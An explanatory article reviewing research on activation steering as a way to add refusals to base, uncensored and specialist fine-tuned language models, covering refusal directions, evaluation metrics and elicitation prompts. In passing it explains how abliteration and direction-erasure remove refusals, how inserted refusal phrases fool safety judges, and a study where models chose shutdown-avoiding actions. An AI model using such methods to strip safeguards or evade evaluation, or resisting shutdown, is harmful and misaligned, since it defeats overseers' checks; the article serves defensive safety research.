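# Activation steering as a safety repair for language models without safety training

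## Models that were never taught to refuse, and how steering might change them

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers the model computes as it runs, while leaving its weights, or stored parameters, unchanged. Researchers have used steering to shift a model's tone, its truthfulness and its readiness to refuse. One proposed use is as a safety repair, for people who want a model to stop answering harmful requests but cannot or do not want to retrain it.

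Most well-known chat models refuse to explain how to build a bomb because their developers trained them to. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. A model can lack the refusal training for several reasons, and the reason affects what a repair can use in the model.

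### Three kinds of unsafe model

A base model, which has been trained only to predict text, is the clearest example of a model that was never taught to refuse. Base models can still refuse some requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in one test.

An uncensored model follows instructions, but its makers left out or removed its refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, along with 8,164 compressed copies, many of them small enough for a home computer. Models from the Dolphin series run 30% of the 1,643 applications that the survey found on GitHub. 10a Labs attributes that share mainly to convenience, since a single command installs Dolphin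 from a popular registry. A quarter of the applications were openly malicious, and their owners have no use for a safety repair, but people running the document-processing tools that make up another 16% might.

Some makers of uncensored models fine-tune a model (train it further) on conversations with every refusal filtered out. Others use "abliteration", which finds the internal signal that accompanies refusal and suppresses it. The first kind of model may never have learned to refuse, while the second learned to refuse before the signal was suppressed, so there is no reason to expect the two to respond alike to a repair.

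Models tuned from a base model for specialist work can also lack safety training. In *InferAligner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made three such models from the base version of Llama 2 7B, using finance, medicine and mathematics data mixed with ordinary conversations. The models gave harmful answers to 38.4%, 31.6% and 36.8% of harmful instructions respectively. The training wasn't intended to make them unsafe, but it didn't teach them to refuse.

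All three differ from a safety-trained model that someone wants to make stricter. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) applied one method, a permanent edit to the weights, to both kinds of model. Before any edit, the nine safety-trained chat models gave safe responses to between 79.5% and 99.8% of harmful requests, compared with between 23.5% and 65.8% for the four Dolphin models. The researchers wrote that the Dolphin models had "little to no refusal signal to extract". Making a safety-trained model stricter means strengthening a signal it already has, so success there is weak evidence about models that lack one. A good deal of the literature on "steering for safety" concerns only safety-trained models.

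### Layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs to thousands of entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second part, a small network called an MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Both parts read the vector and add their output to it:

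x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running vector is the residual stream, and the numbers in it at any point are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Steering is possible because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. A vector added at a middle layer therefore remains part of the sum that later layers receive, unless one of them cancels it.

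Steering relies on the idea that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space, so that moving the activations in one of these directions makes the text more positive, for example, or more French. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linear representation hypothesis and points out that steering does not need it to hold for every concept in every model. Steering needs only enough approximate linearity for adding a vector to have a predictable effect. The paper also compares steering with fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. Steering changes the activations, and anyone can undo it by no longer adding the vector.

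### Finding a direction and adding it

The commonest recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt, where the model has read the whole request and is about to answer. Do the same for a set of harmless prompts. Average each set and subtract:

v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

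The sets can be small. Abu Shairah and colleagues used 50 pairs of prompts, and Wang and colleagues used 64 prompts of each kind.

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give the activations (3, 2) and (5, 4), with a mean of (4, 3). Two harmless prompts give (0, 3) and (2, 1), with a mean of (1, 2). The difference in means is v = (3, 1). The two sets differ mostly in the first number, and averaging has removed the variation within each set.

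Steering by addition then changes an activation h into

h' = h + αv

where α, the steering strength, is a number that the experimenter chooses. If a new request produces h = (2, 2), then α = 1 moves it to (5, 3) and α = 0.5 moves it half as far, to (3.5, 2.5). A negative α pushes the other way: α = −1 gives (−1, 1). In the set-up of *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), the addition happens at every token position and again for each new token the model writes, with positive α to bring about refusal and negative α to bring about compliance. Some methods add the vector only when a test on the activations, a gate, marks the request as harmful.

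Many researchers first rescale v to length 1, which in the example turns (3, 1) into roughly (0.95, 0.32), so a strength of 4 may mean quite different pushes in different papers. A more important problem is that subtraction keeps every consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, whether or not it has to do with harm. Wang and colleagues took their harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of instructions, and their harmless ones from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions, so their vector could carry some of the difference between an instruction and a question.

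### What the 2024 result established

Modern interest in steering refusal goes back to a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They studied open chat models that already had safety training and computed the difference between the models' mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they erased this one direction from the residual stream, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused even harmless ones. A repair depends on the second result, which shows that the direction can cause refusal, not just accompany it.

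Later work has questioned whether a single direction controls refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) contrasts the 2024 result with later findings of several independent refusal directions and treats the number needed for reliable control as unsettled. In the experiments of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), amplifying any of 11 geometrically distinct directions had similar effects, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Erasing the safety-related direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that should be refused for other reasons, such as incomplete questions. This dispute probably matters more for removing refusal than for adding it, since adding it requires only one direction that works.

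A harder problem for the repair is that the 2024 result came from chat models that had already learned to refuse. Safety training can give a model both an internal state associated with declining and later layers that turn that state into words of refusal. The difference in means finds the state, and the later layers then produce the refusal. In a model without safety training, either might be missing. Harmful and harmless prompts may still produce different activations, because a model trained on a lot of text can distinguish a question about poison from one about pastry. But the resulting vector might only mark the request as harmful without making the model decline. And if the later layers don't turn the state into a refusal, even a true refusal direction borrowed from another model might have little effect. The 2024 experiments could not settle this, because every model in them had both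 the internal state and the layers that act on it.

### What a repair has to pass

A repaired model should refuse harmful requests that were not used to find the steering direction. It should also resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or reframe a harmful request, for instance as role play. And it should still do ordinary work, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on any count of harmful answers. Making a chat model refuse a harmless request, as in the 2024 result, was good evidence that the direction causes refusal, but in a repaired model the same behaviour is a fault called over-refusal.

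Abu Shairah and colleagues tested models on 550 harmful requests in 11 categories, four collections of jailbreaks and other adversarial prompts, 512 harmless instructions to catch over-refusal, and standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Wang and colleagues combined 10 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful instructions to make 500 attacks, and measured usefulness by each specialist model's accuracy in its own field.

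Most of the safety results are reported as one of two rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. The harm refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that get a response judged safe, so higher is safer. The two would add up to 100% if they were measured on the same prompts with the same judge, but published figures rarely are. Abu Shairah and colleagues, for example, measured harm refusal on one set of requests using Llama Guard 3 as the judging model, and attack success on other sets using WildGuard. Before any repair, the Dolphin model they tested, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, had a harm refusal rate of 65.8% and an attack success rate of 90.3% on one family of jailbreaks.

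The name "harm refusal rate" is also misleading. A vague or useless answer can count as safe, so 65.8% does not mean that the Dolphin model declined two requests in three. "Attack success" is a similarly loose term. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the response is harmful, while *What Drives Representation Steering?* counts it as successful when the model does not refuse.

### Why two scorers disagree about the same answer

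Much of the disagreement between scoring methods arises because an answer can avoid refusing without being harmful. Keyword matching, which takes the least compute, searches the answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Another method uses a model to assess the answer for harm, often together with the request.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a fake news story. The model responds with a silly headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, and points out that the story isn't true. The keyword match finds no refusal and records a successful attack. A human reader may well decide that the headline could not plausibly hurt anyone, and models used as judges can reach either verdict, depending on whether their instructions cover misinformation.

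Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators on the same answers to see how much the choice of evaluator matters. Their human annotator found 48 successes among 1,040 responses to one attack. Keyword matching missed 7 of those and counted 27 others. OpenAI's moderation classifier did worse, missing 35 and adding 45, partly because it evaluated only the response and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The pass mark also affected the results. On one judge's scale of 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only a 5 did. The human labels came from one person, so they are more a reference point than the truth.

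Judging models generally do better than keyword matching. On 120 answers that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, a keyword match agreed with the labels 60.8% of the time and their GPT-3.5 judge 98.2%, though the sample was small and the team had designed the judge. But judges tend to overrate an answer that opens with "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" and then supplies no guide, according to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark of scoring methods. The opposite error is more worrying for steering. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting a refusal phrase into a harmful answer can flip a judge's verdict to harmless, and that WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 were among those affected.

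Steering pushes a model towards the phrases that keyword matching counts as refusals. A model that apologises and then answers the harmful request anyway would pass a keyword match and might also pass a judge. Steering can also produce text that is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues found this in one experiment, where the attack success rate fell but the answers were unclear in intent and sometimes off topic. They added a five-point safety score to distinguish such answers from real refusals. Wan and colleagues advise checking an evaluator against a small hand-labelled sample before trusting it. When steering is used as a repair, that sample ought to include answers from the steered model, because a judge that classifies the original model's answers correctly may misclassify the new ones.

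## Finding out what the unrepaired model already does

The repair starts with measuring the unrepaired model, because a model that gives harmful answers may not recognise the requests as harmful, or may recognise them and answer anyway. Steering can plausibly fix a model that recognises harm. It is much less likely to fix one that doesn't, because a push towards refusal would then affect harmful and harmless requests alike. The measurement also provides a baseline for later results. A repaired model that refuses 60% of harmful requests is a success if it refused 5% before the repair, but close to a failure if it refused 55%.

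### Whether the model can tell harmful requests apart

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, tested whether base and chat models from five families internally distinguish harmful prompts from normal ones. They trained simple classifiers to separate the two using the activations at each prompt's last token, layer by layer. Before the first layer, the classifiers did little better than guessing. A few layers later, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time, and they did about as well on base models as on chat models.

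The team then converted the middle-layer activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. In chat models, harmful prompts produced words with a negative tone and normal prompts produced words with a positive one. The base version of Llama 2 7B produced the same neutral formatting words, such as "answer", for both. This result is encouraging for a repair, because the information about harm is present and only its connection to a refusal seems to be missing.

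The 95% figure probably overstates what the models recognise, though. Like a difference in means, a classifier can pick up differences unrelated to harm, and here the harmful prompts came from published test collections while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters in safety-trained models. Its classifiers scored at least 98% on prompts from the collections they were trained on, but detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two new collections. When the team rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", the classifiers still flagged most of them as harmful. A simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using activations, did nearly as well on prompts from the training collections.

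A tester should train the classifier on one pair of collections, test it on another, and include harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that asking the model directly whether a request was harmful worked far better than the classifiers. Asking directly would suit an uncensored model, which follows instructions, better than a base model, which may just continue the text.

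Even if a model does recognize harmful requests, that recognition may not give us a direction for refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions it found in GPT-OSS, a safety-trained model, have a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean they are at right angles.

### How often base models refuse

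The more direct measurement is to send the model harmful requests and count the refusals. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Connor Kissane and colleagues did this with 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. They tested three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and a chat version of each. They always took the model's most probable next token and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

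The 3% rate on harmless requests matters as much as the 48% rate on harmful ones, because a model that produced refusal phrases out of general confusion would produce them for both. The 45-point gap means the base models were responding to something about the harmful requests, although, as with the classifiers, that could partly be the wording.

Later tests found the same behaviour at very different rates. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and again counted refusal phrases at the start of the answer. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection, and *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) used 200 direct harmful requests.

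| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.0% | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.2% | Yu and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 15.6% | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen | 97.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| LLaMA | 47.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| Ministral | 29.5% | Peng and colleagues |

Refusal rates vary too much to assume that any particular base model refuses about half of harmful requests. Two Qwen base models refused 35% and 97.5%, but the tests also differed, so the gap shouldn't be attributed entirely to the models. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals were fewer but also selective, since it refused only 1% of harmless prompts.

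Yu and colleagues also asked whether the refusals depend on an identifiable part of the base model. They searched the MLPs for a small set of neurons that would refuse when run alone, while the rest of the model would comply without them. In each of three models, they found such a set containing less than 1% of the neurons. Removing it cut refusals to below 1% and raised attack success to around 90%, while removing the same number of random neurons did far less damage.

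This is good evidence that pretraining alone can leave a model with some working mechanism for refusal, but weaker evidence that the mechanism is in one place. The search picked units whose removal would make the model comply, which gave them an advantage over the random units. When the team repeated the search on one model, the sets of units it found overlapped by only 26%.

### Refusals that plead incompetence

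LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests in Kissane and colleagues' test. Its refusals were short and blunt, and sometimes just repeated the instruction, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long, moralising explanations. Under steering, LLaMA 1 often answered that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. The team called these answers "incompetent refusals".

A phrase matcher treats "I can't help with that, it's dangerous" and "I can't help with that, I don't know how" the same. Both answers are safe for the person who receives them, but the difference may matter for the repair, because a steering direction measured from claims of ignorance could make the model claim ignorance about everything. Two possible checks are to sort a sample of the refusals by hand and to include harmless requests of similar difficulty. A model that declines to explain a nerve agent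 because it lacks the chemistry knowledge should also decline many harmless chemistry questions.

### Where the refusals come from

Readers of Kissane and colleagues' result disputed whether the models were really base models. ChatGPT's answers had spread across the web before developers trained Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, so both models could have picked up its refusals. The Qwen2 technical report also describes adding instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models to the pretraining data, and one commenter suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Google filtered Gemma 2's data to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances", and a refusal may be the most likely continuation for a model that has seen few harmful answers.

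Other commenters thought that refusal needed no special explanation, because a base model could reasonably predict that an assistant would refuse a harmful request. One added that the same model would probably predict that a "henchman" would have fewer scruples. One of the post's authors guessed that people simply often write "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" online.

LLaMA 1 is evidence that chatbot transcripts in the training data are not the whole reason base models refuse requests. It refused about half of the requests, even though its web text dates from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Because of LLaMA 1, the commenter who had proposed filtering as an explanation withdrew the argument, but still thought that filtering and ChatGPT text could explain why newer base models refuse more fluently. That may be right, but LLaMA 1's refusals could also be blunter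 because it is a less capable model.

Pythia 12B is a clearer case because its training text, a collection called the Pile, is public and dates from 2020, before ChatGPT and before developers routinely mixed instruction data into pretraining. Its 13% refusal rate comes from a test that Kissane's team ran in reply to the comments. So a model can learn to refuse some requests without training on ChatGPT text or routinely added instruction data. Because the rate is low, those sources may still contribute to refusals in newer models, but Pythia also often produced nonsense, which gave it fewer chances to refuse.

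A second run with Pythia gave the most striking support for the idea that text about assistants is enough. The team put Vicuna's system prompt before each request. The prompt describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and it doesn't mention refusing. Pythia then refused 100% of the harmful requests, though many of the refusals were incompetent. But without the refusal rate for harmless requests, we can't tell whether the prompt brought out caution about harm or made the model refuse everything.

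*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence that text about AI shapes how a base model plays an assistant. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then tested each model on dilemmas in which an AI assistant had to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, cut this to 9%. Removing most discussion of AI instead cut it to 31%. The dilemmas were multiple-choice questions, not harmful requests, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't explain any particular refusal rate. It also suggests that ordinary writing about AI, which includes villainous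 AIs, can make the predicted assistant behave worse.

Developers' own choices of data can have a similar effect. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding passages of reflection on safety to the pretraining text lowered attack success on the base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in another version of the method, before any fine-tuning. The explanations in the dispute are therefore compatible. Text about assistants and ordinary statements of not knowing something seem to be enough for some refusal, and modern pretraining data probably adds more. A repair may therefore have more existing refusal behavior to build on in a recent base model than in an older one, but the developer may not have published enough about the data for anyone to predict how much.

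### How the prompt changes the baseline

A chat model normally receives each request inside a template, fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model has no official template, so the tester has to pick one. Kissane and colleagues found that Qwen's base model handled the Qwen chat template well, but Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until they changed the label "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1, they left out Vicuna's system prompt to avoid hinting at how the model should behave. Such hints can have a large effect. In the Pythia result, one short description of an assistant raised the refusal rate from 13% to 100% with no change to the weights.

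The first few words of the answer also affect what a base model refuses. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) supplied the opening of the answer for the base model Olmo 3 7B and let it write the rest. The model tended to refuse both harmful and harmless requests when the answer opened with "I'm sorry". It refused less and gave more harmful answers when the opening was "Okay,". When the opening was a full stop, two line breaks and then "Okay", it became more selective and behaved more like its own post-trained versions.

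Olmo's training data is public, and the researchers found that these openings corresponded to different kinds of training document. For mathematics, they also tested whether the training data was the cause by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of it and retraining the model. "Chicken" then became an opening that improved the model's reasoning. For refusal, the only evidence is the correspondence, but it is consistent with a base model that has learned several ways of answering a harmful request and follows whichever one the prompt makes likely.

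The unrepaired model's refusal rate depends on both the model and the prompt. If the baseline is measured with one template and the steered model with another, an effect of the template may be mistaken for an effect of the repair. The tester should use the template and system prompt that the deployed model will have, and ideally repeat the baseline with a second template to see how much the refusal rate changes. The requests, the method of choosing tokens, the maximum answer length and the judge should also stay the same. In *RAS* (2026), for example, every version of a model answers by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, with at most 512 new tokens, and the same judge scores the answers using the same instructions. Greedy decoding makes the comparison repeatable, though it can miss harmful answers that the model would give only some of the time.

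The fewer requests are tested, the harder it is to tell whether a repair worked. If the unrepaired model refuses 48 of 100 requests, its true refusal rate on requests of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 58%, so if it refuses 55 of 100 after the repair, the repair may have had no effect.

Using the same judge throughout doesn't help if it misclassifies incoherent text. *ASCII Attack* (2026) compared answers from the chat model Gemma 4 31B with and without its chat template. Matching refusal phrases gave a difference in compliance of 52.5 percentage points, three to six times the difference measured by judge models. Without the template, the model often produced garbled text, which contains no refusal phrase and so counted as compliance. Base models are also prone to producing such text, so it makes sense to count incoherent answers separately from refusals and harmful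 answers.

Templates can also distort measurements of the activations. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, compared three base models with their safety-trained versions. The usual comparison gives the safety-trained model its chat template and the base model plain text, which mixes the effect of safety training with the effect of formatting. This made the change look more complex, with 2.0 to 3.9 times as many directions needed to capture 95% of the difference as when both models received the same template. To recover the refusal direction, Nakamura had to match the templates and also subtract the difference between the two models on harmless prompts.

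## Obtaining a refusal direction from a model that rarely refuses

The difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts gives a refusal direction only if the model was about to refuse the harmful ones. Otherwise the vector may represent only harmfulness, or the usual topics of harmful requests.

Suppose again that the residual stream held only two numbers, this time the harmfulness of the request and the model's readiness to refuse. In a safety-trained model, harmful prompts might average (4, 3) and harmless ones (1, 0), so v = (3, 3). In a model that answers everything, harmful prompts might average (4, 0) and harmless ones still (1, 0), so v = (3, 0). Adding (3, 0) makes any request look more harmful, but this leads to a refusal only if the later layers connect harmfulness to refusal.

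### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which in a chat model comes after the template tokens that close the user's turn. They had noticed that chat models refused far fewer harmful instructions without those template tokens, which suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens.

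Cases where the model accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one helped separate harmfulness from refusal. At the last token of the prompt, activations for accepted harmful instructions clustered with those for accepted harmless ones, so they reflected whether the model would refuse. At the last token of the instruction, which comes earlier, activations reflected how harmful the instruction was. A difference in means therefore gives a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token.

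Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so an experimenter can't tell from a rise in refusals which one they have found. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm, because "No" is both the correct answer and the sort of word that steering towards refusal would make more likely. When a reader raised a similar point, the team replied that the direction may directly elicit refusal words without amounting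 to a "true refusal".

Steering a model towards refusal words may be enough for a repair. A harmfulness direction helps only if the model already declines what it considers harmful. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model's internal representation of harmfulness survived fine-tuning to accept harmful instructions. So an uncensored model may well still have a harmfulness direction, and the ordinary recipe could easily find that instead of a refusal direction. But they studied only instruction-tuned models, and a base model's prompt may have no equivalent of the later position.

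The choice of layer also affects how well the two directions separate. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token position. In the safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the two were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. The separation also appeared in four other families of instruction-tuned models. A vector taken from a middle layer, as in many steering experiments, is therefore likely to mix the two.

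### The model's own activations

The most convenient source of a refusal direction is the model being repaired, and Wang and colleagues tried this with their three specialist models. Adding the models' own harmful-minus-harmless vectors did not effectively lower attack success. Subtracting them did, but it also produced the unclear, sometimes off-topic answers, which often scored between 2.5 and 3.5 on the team's five-point safety scale.

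The same vectors worked well for detecting harmful requests, though. Wang and colleagues' method uses the unsafe model's own vector to detect these requests, and only then steers the model towards refusal, using a vector from another model. So these models had a usable harmfulness direction, but adding it did not make them decline, much like the (3, 0) vector in the example.

Kissane and colleagues had more success with base models. They took the difference in means over 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and added it at every token position, at the layer it came from, with a tuned strength. Steering raised the base models' refusals of harmful requests from an average of 48% to over 88%, but it also made the models refuse some harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, erasing the direction almost eliminated the base model's ordinary refusals, so those models seem to have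 been using it already. In LLaMA 1 7B, adding the model's own vector produced refusals, often of the "incompetent" kind, but erasing the direction did not stop the model from refusing.

Llama 3.1 8B falls in between. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, adding the base model's own direction raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%. Erasing it lowered refusals of harmful prompts only from 21% to 17%, so the model's few natural refusals depended little on it.

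Even a model that still refuses most harmful requests can be a poor source of a refusal direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a general instruction dataset, which lowered its harm refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%. They then applied Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), their method of writing a direction into the weights, and the rate recovered only to 85.5%. When they applied ROSI before the fine-tuning instead, the rate was still 98.6% afterward. They suggest that fine-tuning disrupts a model's representation of safety in ways a single direction can't easily repair.

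If the model refuses some harmful requests, contrasting them with the harmful requests it answers is better than contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) computes its refusal vector as the average activation on the refused prompts minus the average on the answered ones. Since both sets are harmful, harmfulness mostly cancels. In the example, the result would be (4, 3) − (4, 0) = (0, 3), which has only a refusal component. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) likewise contrasts activations that led to refusal with activations that led to acceptance.

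Sorting by behaviour takes more prompts when refusals are rare. At Pythia 12B's refusal rate of 13%, an experimenter would need nearly 400 harmful requests to collect 50 refusals. The refused requests may also be the most extreme ones, or the hardest for the model to interpret, and the vector would then contain some of that difference as well as refusal.

### An aligned sibling

The vectors that worked for Wang and colleagues came from Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's safety-trained model built on the same base. Adding them reduced attack success on direct harmful instructions from over 30% to 0.0% in all three specialist models, and the answers were clear refusals. Subtracting them made the answers more harmful, as expected of a real refusal direction.

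The same method, including the awkward contrast between AdvBench instructions and TruthfulQA questions, worked with Llama 2 7B Chat's activations after failing with the specialist models' own, so that contrast can't be the whole reason for the earlier failure. More likely, the specialist models often weren't about to refuse the harmful prompts when the team recorded their activations, whereas Llama 2 7B Chat was.

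Vectors from Qwen 7B Chat and InternLM 7B Chat also worked on models tuned from the corresponding base models. For InternLM, the team doubled the steering strength from 4 to 8 because its chat model had relatively poor safety training. A chat model that refuses unreliably probably gives a weaker direction, so it's worth measuring its refusal rate before using it.

The sibling can be a distant relative. Wang and colleagues added the Llama 2 7B Chat vectors to LLaVA, which accepts both images and text. LLaVA's developers built it by training a version of the chat model Vicuna, itself a fine-tune of Llama 2, on visual data. The steered LLaVA refused all the harmful requests in a test set of 100 that combined images and text. The two further rounds of training had evidently not changed the meaning of the direction much.

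Sibling vectors also work on base models. When Kissane and colleagues steered base models with vectors from the chat versions, the models again refused over 88% of harmful requests, and their answers differed only slightly from those produced with the base models' own vectors. This suggests that the later layers of these base models can turn a refusal state into a refusal, a question the 2024 experiments left open. But the models already refused about half of the requests before steering, so the result may not extend to a base model that almost never refuses.

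A direction can be transferred only between models with the same hidden size, because activation vectors must have the same number of entries to be added. Abu Shairah and colleagues found no matching pair among the models they had tested, so they added Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct to pair with Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct. Each became harder to attack after an edit with the other's vector, and the 14B model improved more with the 32B model's vector than with its own. The researchers suggest that the larger model may have learned a more distinct representation of safety. The experiment shows that directions can transfer between models of different depths, but both models already had safety training, so it doesn't show that a model without it would respond in the same way.

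### An elicitation prompt

An uncensored model follows instructions, including instructions to refuse. Abu Shairah and colleagues used this to obtain a refusal direction from each of four Dolphin models. They wrote a system prompt that told the model to help only with safe and lawful requests, listed the kinds of request to refuse and ruled out hypothetical answers. It also told the model to begin every refusal with "I am sorry" or "I can't" and add a brief reason. They put this prompt before both harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the activations and took the difference between the two sets' means. They removed the prompt for the tests.

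The same prompt comes before both sets of instructions, so subtracting one average from the other cancels most of the effect of its wording. The prompt's remaining effect is to make the model treat the two sets differently. The harmful average moves from about (4, 0) to about (4, 3), while the harmless average stays near (1, 0).

The table gives each model's harm refusal rate before any edit, after an edit with a direction measured under the elicitation prompt, and after an edit with a direction measured without that prompt.

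| Model | Unedited | Direction measured with the prompt | Direction measured without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Dolphin 3.0 Qwen 2.5 3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Dolphin 3.0 Mistral 24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

With the prompt, every model improved by 22 to 36 percentage points. Compliance with harmless instructions stayed at 99.4% or higher, so the edit did not simply make the models refuse everything. Compliance stayed high partly because the researchers selected the direction that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts without changing the output probabilities on harmless ones by more than a set amount.

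Without the prompt, the edit made three of the four models less safe, so a badly measured direction can do harm. The 1B model also lost 5 to 7 points on five of six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the edit may have disrupted that model more generally.

Abu Shairah and colleagues plotted the activations of the Qwen-based 3B model and found that harmful and harmless instructions overlapped heavily without the prompt but formed more distinct clusters with it. In the table, only the Llama-based 8B model had a direction that worked fairly well even without the prompt. The researchers suggest that uncensoring may not have completely erased that model's safety signal.

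The 1B model improved but still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful requests. Perhaps a model that small doesn't reliably follow a long system prompt. If so, many of the activations treated as refusals would have come from prompts it was about to answer. An experimenter can check for this by counting refusals under the elicitation prompt before measuring activations.

That count should include harmless requests, because an elicitation prompt is useful only if it makes the model refuse selectively. If Vicuna's system prompt made Pythia 12B refuse every request, harmful or harmless, both averages would contain the refusal component and the subtraction would remove it: (4, 3) − (1, 3) = (3, 0).

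### Refusing and complying openings

The remaining source is refusals written by the researchers, so the model doesn't have to refuse anything. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) followed each of 100 harmless instructions, such as "Explain dark matter", with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and 100 of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"). This gave 10,000 contrasting pairs.

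They recorded the average activation over the opening alone, at each layer. They then centred the data on the midpoint between the refusing and complying examples and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, instead of taking a difference in means. Because the two halves of each pair shared an instruction, they differed mainly in whether the answer had begun as a refusal. In the example, the contrast is between (1, 3) and (1, 0), so harmfulness does not contribute to it.

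The method worked on several models that seldom refused. Hermes 2 Pro, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, went from refusing 19.3% of harmful prompts to refusing 98.0%. NeuralDaredevil, another Llama 3 model with documentation that is a guide to uncensoring by abliteration, went from 25.8% to 99.1%. Danube 3 Chat gained the least among the weakly refusing models, going from 46.2% to 77.1%.

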